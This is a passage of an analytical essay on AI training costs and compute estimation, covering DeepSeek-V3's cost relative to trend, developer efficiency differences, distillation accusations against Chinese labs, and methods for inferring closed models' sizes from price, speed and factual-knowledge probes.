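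3. V3 is worse than Sonnet by about 2x "on the scaling curve", meaning that a model at V3's level should cost half as much as one at Sonnet's level.
4. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so it would be normal for V3 to cost 8 times less than Sonnet.
5. The actual difference is no larger than that, so V3 is on trend "at best".

The dates in the first step are plausible. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, finds it puzzling that Sonnet's stated training cut-off is April 2024, since a developer would presumably choose the cut-off before training starts. If the stated date is right, Anthropic trained Sonnet at the end of Amodei's window or later, and the lag was about seven months or less.

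Amodei's figure of 4x a year is a guess. He starts from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year, which covers only better algorithms. He thinks progress has sped up since, and he adds gains from hardware and from using it more efficiently. For comparison, he notes that Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price, but the price of using a model also depends on the developer's profit margin.

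The essay's calculation is also slightly inconsistent. A fall of 4x a year gives a factor of 3 to 4 over the 9–12 months between Sonnet's training and the essay, but only 2.2 to 3.2 over the 7–10 months between Sonnet's and V3's training runs. Doubling the lower range for V3's weaker performance gives 4.5 to 6.3 instead of 8.

The factor of two in the third step has the least support. Amodei calls it "quite generous" to DeepSeek but doesn't show how he got it. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matches Sonnet on many standard benchmarks and is slightly behind it on software engineering, but Amodei says Sonnet is much better at real-world coding. A forecaster who considers the models equally capable should leave the factor out, while one who cares mostly about coding might choose a larger one.

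If "a few" tens of millions means $20–50 million, Sonnet cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3. The table shows the expected ratio over 7–10 months at Amodei's rate and at three rates from the previous section.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected ratio if V3 equals Sonnet | Expected ratio if V3 is 2× worse |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.9–2.5 | 3.8–5.0 |
| 4× (Amodei) | 2.2–3.2 | 4.5–6.3 |
| 10× | 3.8–6.8 | 7.7–13.6 |
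| 16× | 5.0–10.1 | 10.1–20.2 |

At Amodei's rate, and with his factor of two, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost $25–35 million and somewhat cheaper than the trend if Sonnet cost $50 million. Without the factor of two, V3 was cheaper than the trend at any Sonnet cost in the range, by up to a factor of four. Epoch AI's best guess is now that compute falls 10x a year, and at that rate V3 looks ordinary or even expensive.

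Amodei's conclusion that V3 was roughly on trend is therefore better supported than his figure of 8x. But the two costs may not be comparable, because DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, while Amodei doesn't say what chip prices he assumed or which training stages his cost figure includes. Even so, the ratio is far below the factor of hundreds implied by the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost others billions.

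### Disputes over the $5.6 million

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* finds it implausible that DeepSeek understated its costs, which some people had suspected. Amodei also accepts the reported cost, while noting that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens. The published chip-hours and tokens imply a utilization of 35%, which is normal. A false report would pass this check only if DeepSeek had understated both by a similar factor.

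Patel and colleagues object to calling the $6 million the cost of the model, which they compare to quoting the price of one component as the price of a whole product. They believe that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, share about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimate that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. But High-Flyer also uses these chips for trading, and DeepSeek uses them to serve customers and develop other models, so most of that money isn't part of V3's cost.

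Lambert considers the published compute figure a legitimate way to compare models, and he thinks V3 is extremely good for its training compute relative to its peers, probably including some closed models. But he calls it "deceptive" to treat the rental price of the final run as the cost of the model. He puts the cost of running DeepSeek for a year closer to $500 million, though he admits to knowing little about business costs in China.

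Lambert also doubts that another company could have repeated the run for the same price. By his count, only three to five other labs had carried out so many of these optimisations well, and DeepSeek did not release its training data or full code. He expected $5.5 million to become a realistic price for a V3-level model within a few years.

The peer-reviewed R1 paper may support DeepSeek's account of R1's training, but the $294,000 spent on adding to an existing model is little evidence of what companies need to spend on research, larger models and serving customers. The press sometimes drew the opposite conclusion. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* took the paper as vindicating DeepSeek and challenging big tech's spending.

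Readers also questioned Amodei's account in the online discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. One asked why investors expected such enormous revenue for NVIDIA if frontier models cost only $10–100 million. Amodei gives part of the answer in his essay, where he writes that labs have many more chips than they need for their headline models and use the rest for research and for larger models that aren't ready. In another comment, a reader asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek taught to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples. The ARC Prize team, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1.

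### What forecasters had reason to revise

V3 lowered the upper limit on what it must cost to train a model of GPT-4o's class from about $62 million to $5.6 million. The higher figure is what the final run of Llama 3.1 405B would cost at $2 per GPU-hour. That model, released five months before V3, had been the best-documented one at that level. After V3, forecasters could no longer assume that only companies able to spend tens of millions of dollars on a single run could build such a model.

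The cost of training GPT-4o remained uncertain. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares V3's training cost of $5–6 million with about $100 million for GPT-4o, a nearly twentyfold difference. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $61 million at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. But Epoch's estimate assumes that OpenAI was about as efficient as the better open developers of 2024.

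V3 made that assumption harder to defend. Its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11.5 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which was released seven months earlier. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x to 16x a year, seven months of progress explain a factor of 1.9 to 5. The remaining factor of 2.3 to 6 could mean that DeepSeek used compute more efficiently than OpenAI, or that its model benefited from the outputs of stronger models. It could also mean that OpenAI used much less compute than Epoch AI estimated.

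The choice of open developer also mattered more after these results. Meta and DeepSeek differed so much in training efficiency that a forecaster could no longer assume a closed lab was "about as efficient as open developers" without saying which one.

Amodei's remark about Sonnet's training cost offered a rare independent check on Epoch AI's benchmark-based compute estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilization, $20–50 million pays for 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimate is slightly above that range. Cheaper chips or better utilization could easily explain the difference, but so could a modest efficiency advantage for Anthropic. Even a vague cost figure from the developer is therefore valuable, and Epoch AI later used a similar one to estimate the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

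### Why planned spending didn't fall

Cheaper training does not necessarily reduce total spending. In Amodei's example, a better method cuts the cost of reaching a given level of performance from $100 million to $50 million. The developer still spends $100 million or more, because the better model this buys is worth so much more. Amodei expected US labs to adopt DeepSeek's improvements and go on to train models costing billions of dollars.

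Patel and colleagues reported early signs of this within days of the market fall. They saw demand for the new models raising the prices of H100s and H200s, which a GPU glut should have lowered. Spending has since grown a great deal. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This growth fits Amodei's prediction, though demand for AI might have grown just as fast without efficiency gains. V3 was a good reason to lower estimates of the cost of matching an existing capability, but not estimates of the cost of the next frontier model.

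### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, sixteen months after V3. The abstract of the V3 report gave the model's GPU-hours, but the abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* gives neither GPU-hours nor cost. At V3's cost per operation, pretraining would have cost about $4 million for V4-Flash and $16 million for V4-Pro, but DeepSeek may have used different chips.

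V4-Flash is the better test of whether training kept getting more efficient, because its pretraining compute is close to that of V3.2, the updated version of V3. DeepSeek compared the two on the same internal tests before post-training. V4-Flash did better on 17 of the 24 benchmarks, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute compared with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ for V3.2.

MMLU-Pro scores give a rough estimate of the efficiency gain. V4-Flash scored 68.3% and V3.2 65.5%, a difference equivalent to 1.4 times the compute at the slope estimated by Mertens and colleagues. V4-Flash also used 1.4 times less compute than V3.2, so it was about twice as efficient. V4-Pro scored 73.5% with 2.8 times V3.2's compute, a gain of only 1.1x. Since V3.2 got nearly all of its pretraining in 2024, these gains took about sixteen months. If the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen 4x a year,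 the gain over that period would have been 6.3x.

One benchmark is weak evidence, and the others give different results. V4-Flash scored much lower than V3.2 on BigCodeBench, a coding test (56.8 against 63.9), while V4-Pro scored nearly twice as high as V3.2 on a test of factual recall (55.2 against 28.3). Still, the published pretraining figures don't show efficiency improving at close to 4x a year.

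The finished models show rapid progress. V3 was roughly level with GPT-4o, whereas DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, in its highest-effort mode, is comparable to GPT-5.2 on reasoning tasks. V4-Flash used less pretraining compute than V3, and most of the improvement in reasoning presumably came from post-training and from letting the model reason for longer. A forecaster who looked only at V4-Flash's pretraining compute would underestimate the total compute needed to reach GPT-5.2's level.

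DeepSeek also worked to reduce the cost of running its models. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation V3.2 uses for each new token and 10% of the memory for keys and values. The Decoder lists a price of $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, against $30 for GPT-5.5. As with Sonnet and GPT-4, that gap reflects running costs and profit margins, so it doesn't measure a difference in training cost.

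DeepSeek caught up with o1 quickly, releasing R1 about four months after o1's preview. Amodei expected this to be hard to repeat once the leading labs had scaled up reasoning training, as did Patel and colleagues. DeepSeek itself estimated that V4-Pro trailed the frontier in reasoning by three to six months, so the gap had not clearly widened by April 2026.

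## Whether open and closed labs are equally efficient

DeepSeek-V3 seems to have used compute more efficiently than GPT-4o, but Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-4o already assumes that OpenAI was about as efficient as the better open developers. Nearly every estimate of a closed model's compute from an open one depends on some version of this same-frontier assumption, that open and closed labs need about the same training compute to reach a given capability at a given date.

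The assumption of equal efficiency can fail if a closed lab has methods that nobody else knows, or if all labs have the same methods but one uses them badly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probable examples of models that were inefficient for their size.

### Differences between developers

Mertens and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how much developers differ. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and fitted this equation:

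log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The score is the MMLU-Pro result, corrected for random guessing. The period effect covers improvements that all developers shared, the developer effect covers what one company does better or worse than the rest, and the model effect covers what remains. A developer effect of d corresponds to an efficiency factor of 10^(d/0.789). Microsoft's effect of 1.407 gives a factor of about 61, which means it needs about 1/61 of the compute that the average small developer needs for the same score. DeepSeek's factor is only 2.3.

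The 61x gap is less useful to forecasters than it seems because it is measured against small developers. Among the large companies, the widest gap is 27x, between NVIDIA and DeepSeek. Small developers are also an odd baseline because many of them probably fine-tuned a model that another company had trained. Most of the 809 models come from a public leaderboard where 770 entries derive from 211 base models.

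The 41-fold spread in efficiency is between models of the same company. If OpenAI's models vary as much as other companies' models do, even a forecaster who knew OpenAI's average efficiency exactly would have an 80% interval of about 6x in either direction for any one OpenAI model. Some of that spread is probably error in the compute figures.

### How little this settles for closed labs

OpenAI's developer effect is 0.805, which makes it about 10 times as efficient as the small developers. But the standard error is 0.692, so the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.55 to 2.16. With the slope held at 0.789, OpenAI could be anywhere from 0.2 to 550 times as efficient as the small developers. The intervals for Anthropic and xAI are about as wide.

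The uncertainty is this large because all three companies' models are in the larger half of the sample. The sample has no small OpenAI models to compare with other developers' small models, so the regression can't easily separate the effect of OpenAI's methods from that of its compute. Mertens and colleagues normally estimated a company's effect only if it had more than three models in the data, but they included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI under an exception for well-known developers.

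Forecasters need OpenAI's efficiency relative to a particular open developer. The published coefficients give these central estimates for three versions of the sample:

| Models in the regression | OpenAI relative to Meta | Relative to DeepSeek | Relative to Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 2.2× | 4.6× | 1.5× |
| 122 from major developers | 1.8× | 1.9× | 0.8× |
| The 61 largest of those 122 | 31× | 4.2× | 24× |

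With a Meta model as the reference, the choice of sample changes the estimate of OpenAI's compute by a factor of 17. The last row looks most relevant to frontier models, but it is based on 61 models and has a much flatter slope (0.467), so small differences in score imply large differences in efficiency.

The closed labs' compute figures are also doubtful. Mertens and colleagues found only one source of parameter and token counts for the large proprietary models, the website LifeArchitect.ai, and used its estimates for 16 models. They acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain. For GPT-4.5 they use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about ten times the 3.8 × 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's capability table, and roughly 7 to 30 times the compute that OpenAI's training cluster would have supplied at 40% utilization, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cluster. An older Epoch AI figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵, is lower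 still.

Overestimating a lab's compute makes the lab look inefficient. By Mertens and colleagues' figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which should have raised its log-odds by 2.9. The actual rise was 2.5, even though methods had also improved, so they assign GPT-4.5 a model effect 1.3 below that of Llama 2 70B. With Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the same slope, the expected rise from compute falls to 2.1 and the shortfall shrinks to about 0.5. Much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency may therefore come from the higher compute figure, which is one website's guess.

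This work's most important finding for policy is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the leading labs are equally efficient. Compute at the frontier grew 5,000-fold in the data, so it would account for most of the improvement even if one lab were ten times as efficient as another. A tenfold difference in efficiency would still matter a great deal when estimating a single model's compute.

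Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis on the 793 models left after removing the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and report that compute is still the main driver of frontier progress. The rerun can't test the closed labs' efficiency because it excludes the models in question. It also uses 10^25.8 FLOP for its best model, DeepSeek-V3, which is about 19 times too high, apparently because the calculation counts total rather than active parameters.

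From Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, the scores imply a rise of 1.8 in log-odds (the paper gives 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 comparison). The paper attributes 1.5 of this to compute. If we count only DeepSeek-V3's active parameters and keep the same slope, compute explains only about 0.5, and better methods explain most of the improvement. These numbers are rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the slope. But the rerun supports the 80–90% figure much less than it first appears to.

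### Comparing models directly

A few pairs of models allow a comparison without a regression. OpenAI and Google have both released open-weight models, and Epoch AI rates its compute figures for these as Confident. The table pairs them with models that open developers released at about the same time. It also includes GPT-4.5, whose compute is less certain.

| Closed lab's model | Compute (FLOP) | ECI | Open developer's model | Compute (FLOP) | ECI |
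|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 122.5 | Meta, Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 122.7 |
| Google, Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 131.1 | Meta, Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 | Alibaba, Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.7 | DeepSeek, updated V3 (March 2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 137.2 |

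In 2024, Google needed just over a quarter of the compute Meta did to reach the same score, but a year later it had no visible advantage. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored five points below an Alibaba model trained with the same compute. Within the Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 to 19 points, so Alibaba's five-point lead equals the gain from using 1.8 to 5 times as much compute. However, the uncertainty intervals for the two scores overlap.

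The open models that closed labs have released are the best available evidence on those labs' methods, because the compute figures for these models don't depend on any assumption about efficiency. They show no sign of a large secret advantage. But a closed lab has good reason to keep its best methods out of a model that competitors can download and study, so its flagship models may be more efficient than its open ones.

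GPT-4.5 and the updated V3 came out a month apart with nearly equal scores, but GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as much compute. Different methods alone probably don't explain a gap that large. The first version of V3 scored 133.1, so DeepSeek gained four points in three months with the same pretraining. Post-training can evidently raise the index a lot with little compute, and GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 may also be better at things the index doesn't measure.

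### Which way each difference biases the estimate

The table shows the error a forecaster makes by assuming equal efficiency when one of these differences exists.

| Difference between the labs | Resulting estimate of the closed model's compute |
|---|---|
| The closed lab has unpublished methods | Too high |
| The closed lab runs more experiments or has better researchers | Too high |
| The open developer trained on a stronger model's outputs | Too low |
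| Scarce chips forced the open developer to find savings | Too low |
| The open developer tuned its model to public benchmarks | Too low |
| The open developer copied methods that the closed lab discovered | About right for a final run at the same date, but too low for R&D compute |

### Experiments, talent and unpublished methods

Closed labs have far more compute for experiments. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most of an AI company's compute goes to experiments, so a lab with more compute can try more ideas and check which ones still work at scale. It also benefits more from methods that save more compute as training runs get larger, as the Transformer did.

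Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn more, about $350,000 a year compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and their salaries are still around twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI's essay credits OpenAI and Google with Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and says that labs with more compute are more likely to be the faster innovators than labs with less.

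Good ideas don't always require much compute, though. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper. The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, about 80,000 times less than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training compute, many because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would have been possible if researchers had been limited either to the compute used to train GPT-2 or to eight H100s.

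So open developers could have discovered many of the methods they use without a frontier budget. This is much weaker evidence about the closed labs, because every innovation in the catalogue is public. Closed labs may have needed huge experiments to find their most valuable secret methods, which Barnett couldn't include. He also leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at scale, which can cost much more than the original research.

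Discoveries that require little compute may also be running out. Among innovations that required more than a negligible amount, the compute needed grew 2.5x a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median innovation to require about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, nearly a third of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Closed labs would then have a larger advantage than we would estimate from past innovations.

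### How much distillation saves

Distilling a closed model is the most plausible way for an open developer to match its capabilities with much less compute. A forecaster who used the distilled model to estimate the closed model's training compute would get too low a figure.

The extra training can take very little compute. DeepSeek used R1 to write 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens according to Epoch AI, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. For the 32-billion-parameter version, training on 4 billion tokens takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP under the 6ND rule, about 0.02% of the model's pretraining compute. The resulting model still scored 94.3% on the mathematics test MATH, compared with 97.3% for R1, and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for R1.

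Epoch AI calculates that this kind of training saved several-fold in pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A gap that wide between two tests suggests that some of the benefit is specific to the skill being taught. Epoch AI therefore looked for savings that hold across many tasks:

- Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so six is an upper limit on what distillation saved.
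- OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially of factual knowledge.

Neither case measures training compute directly. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce training compute several-fold while keeping broad capabilities, but probably not tenfold. Small student models also lose a lot of capability. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the same examples from R1, reached only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. A developer that wants strong reasoning in many settings still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

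Distillation also affects the comparison between developers, because Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce". Among the major developers, the smallest model to pass their 15% threshold on MMLU-Pro was NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, which used 50 times less compute than the first model to pass it. Their compute figure for Minitron, 10^21.4 FLOP, is only enough to train a model of that size on about 100 billion tokens. NVIDIA made Minitron by compressing a larger model, and the figure apparently leaves out that model's training. Companies that use teachers therefore look more efficient than they would if the teachers' training compute were included.

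### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made similar allegations against DeepSeek and others in a memo to a US House committee.

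Nathan Lambert suggests assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. MiniMax's total is more than 30 times the size of the dataset DeepSeek used to teach R1's reasoning to the Qwen models, and Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve post-training. DeepSeek's total is less than half the size of that dataset, but its size may understate its value because DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

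Anthropic can count requests to its own systems, and it says it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers. It is harder for Anthropic to know how much the other companies' models improved as a result. It claims that the companies' advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but publishes no measurement of this. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used the accusation to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported.

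Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reports that CNN asked all three accused companies for comment, but includes no reply from any of them. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations either.

The dispute resumed in July, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian's reply that Fable had become public only 15 days before K3 launched. Several AI researchers also objected that the US government had published no evidence. Moonshot had not officially commented at the time, according to ASCII's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026), and Beijing had earlier called such claims groundless.

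Xian's timing argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but weaker against a late round of post-training, which can use a few billion tokens. It also doesn't cover earlier Claude models. The Insider reports in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That fits distillation, but it could also result from training on Claude-written text from the web.

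For compute estimates, how much compute the practice saved matters more than whether it was legitimate. If the accusations are right, a MiniMax or Moonshot model is a poor reference for a Claude model, and an estimate based on it could be several times too low.

### Copying, scarcity and benchmark tuning

Methods also spread without anyone training on another model's outputs. Researchers change jobs, talk to each other and work out what a competitor must have done. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1.

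Copying takes time and may not fully succeed. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, used roughly half the compute but scored 80.3% on a standard test, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Spillovers are the best argument for assuming equal efficiency, because they bring labs closer to the same frontier. They run in both directions. Closed labs can read DeepSeek's papers, and Epoch AI's essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. But open developers still need experiments even when they can copy. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

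A shortage of chips can make an open developer more efficient, because it gives the developer more reason to try a risky method that might save a lot of compute. A lab with a much larger training run has more to lose if the method fails. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Any advantage from such methods shouldn't last long if the developer publishes them.

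Benchmark tuning probably affects open models more than closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones. If tuning adds three points to an open model's ECI, a forecaster would match it to a closed model that is three points too strong. At 7 to 19 points per tenfold increase in compute, the forecaster would then underestimate the closed model's training compute by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

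### What value to assume

Equal efficiency is still a reasonable central assumption when the open developer is among the most efficient of its time and hasn't relied heavily on distillation. Closed labs may plausibly have secret advantages, but nobody outside has measured them, and the open models from OpenAI and Google don't show a consistent lead. In the comparisons with well-documented compute, the closed lab ranged from nearly four times as efficient as the open developer to perhaps a fifth as efficient, so a margin of error of at least a factor of five either way seems sensible.

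Suppose an open model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, with an uncertainty of 3x, and an equally capable closed model came out at the same time. If the two errors are independent, the combined margin is about 7x, and the closed model took between 6 × 10²³ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the open developer relied heavily on a stronger model's outputs, it would be reasonable to triple the central estimate to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

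## Estimating the size of a closed model from outside

If forecasters knew how many active parameters a closed model has and how many tokens it was trained on, they could calculate its training compute without assuming anything about the lab's efficiency. They can't count its parameters directly, but they can observe its price, how fast it generates text and which facts it can recall, which all depend partly on its size.

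### Price and speed

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read all the parameters that the token uses from memory, which limits how fast the model can write:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Suppose a server's chips can together read 40 trillion bytes a second, roughly what eight H200s can do. If the model writes 125 tokens a second, the chips can read at most 320 billion bytes per token. That is enough for 320 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, or 160 billion at 16 bits. Outsiders usually don't know the number format or how many chips are used, and doubling the chips would double the limit.

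Price gives a second limit on the number of active parameters, because each token takes about two operations per active parameter. At $3 an hour for an H200, $10 buys 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations at peak speed. A provider that charged $10 per million tokens could therefore break even on a model with almost 6 trillion active parameters. The real limit is much lower, because chips run far below their peak speed when generating text and the provider wants a profit.

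Price and speed together are more informative about a model's size than either is alone. Providers process many users' requests in one batch, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow down the text each user sees, so a provider can't serve a large model both quickly and cheaply. Mixtures of experts complicate this, because the tokens in a large batch go to different experts and the chips have to read most of the model's parameters. Speed then depends on total as well as active parameters.

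*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated the sizes of the leading models of December 2024 from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply H200s could serve GPT-4 and smaller versions of it. He concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion total parameters. Anthropic served Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 60 tokens a second for $15. A very well optimised system might have served the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a profit, but Erdil assumed a significant markup and so guessed that Sonnet was smaller, with 400 billion total parameters.

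Erdil warns that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also relies on GPT-4's leaked architecture. If GPT-4o activates a smaller share of its parameters than GPT-4 does, it could have more total parameters at the same speed and price.

Open models can help calibrate estimates of size from price because their sizes are public, but prices from different companies are hard to compare. GPT-5.5's output tokens cost 8.6 times as much as those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters. If price were proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have about 420 billion. If OpenAI charges four times its costs and DeepSeek charges only enough to cover its costs, the estimate falls to about 105 billion.

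### Counting what a model knows

A model's factual knowledge gives an estimate of its size that doesn't depend on the provider's hardware or profit margin. A model that has learned to add can add any two numbers, and better training can fit skills like this into fewer parameters. But a model has to store the fact that Hunan Normal University was founded in 1938, because it can't work out the date from general principles.

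If a founding year could plausibly be anywhere from 1500 to 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits. Experiments suggest that language models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so each founding year takes up roughly two to five parameters. A model that knows more obscure facts therefore needs more parameters.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) turns this into a test with 1,400 questions, ranging from the capital of Norway to the research field of little-known computer scientists. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of difficulty using six models of increasing capability. A model's score is its average accuracy across the tiers. The answers would fit in a few thousand parameters, so the test works only if they are a fair sample of everything else the model has memorized.

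Li published the test in April 2026 and later revised it, dropping 89 ambiguous or incorrect questions and calibrating the scores on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size explains 91% of the variation in these models' scores, and each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. The 90% interval spans a factor of about 3.2 in either direction.

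For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 versus 0.41. This is plausibly because the facts are spread across all the experts, and different questions draw on different experts.

The calibration line gives this formula for size:

total parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)

GPT-4o scored 65.4%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.654 leaves 0.412, and dividing that by 0.159 gives 2.59, so the estimate is 10^2.59 billion parameters, or about 390 billion. GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which gives about 620 billion. A leaked figure puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, which is 2.9 times the estimate and just inside the 90% interval.

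Li's results list the models only as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4o", without a release date, so it isn't clear which of OpenAI's several versions of each these scores describe. GPT-4 Turbo has its own entry, and its score of 72.2% implies about 1.0 trillion parameters. That would make it larger than GPT-4, even though it was faster and cheaper.

### How refusals and scoring change the estimate

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, which implies about 236 billion parameters. The same formula gives about 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. Li doesn't think Anthropic's models shrank this much. The later versions more often decline to answer when unsure, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so the estimates for such cautious models are better read as lower bounds.

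Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated size changes about fivefold depending on whether extended reasoning is on. It scored 72.6% with extended reasoning off, which implies 1.1 trillion parameters, and 61.6% with it on, which implies about 225 billion. Li attributes the lower score largely to more refusals.

Subtracting points for wrong answers raises the size estimates for models that often decline to answer and lowers them for models that guess. With no penalty, Li estimates 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1, which almost never declines, and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion. The calibration fits the open models about equally well under either rule, so the fit can't be used to choose the right rule for closed models.

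The first version of the test did penalise wrong answers, and its estimates were much higher, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 720 billion for GPT-4o. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that it raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This mostly raised small models' scores, because they guess more and so lose more points. That flattened the calibration line and inflated the estimates for the largest models. Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

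Benjamin and Lawrence take the sensitivity as evidence that the original method was unreliable, though they consider the core idea sound. They don't claim that 1.5 trillion is the true size. Li responded to their criticism with a revision that puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Very few of the open models used for calibration have 1 trillion parameters or more, so the estimate is largely an extrapolation.

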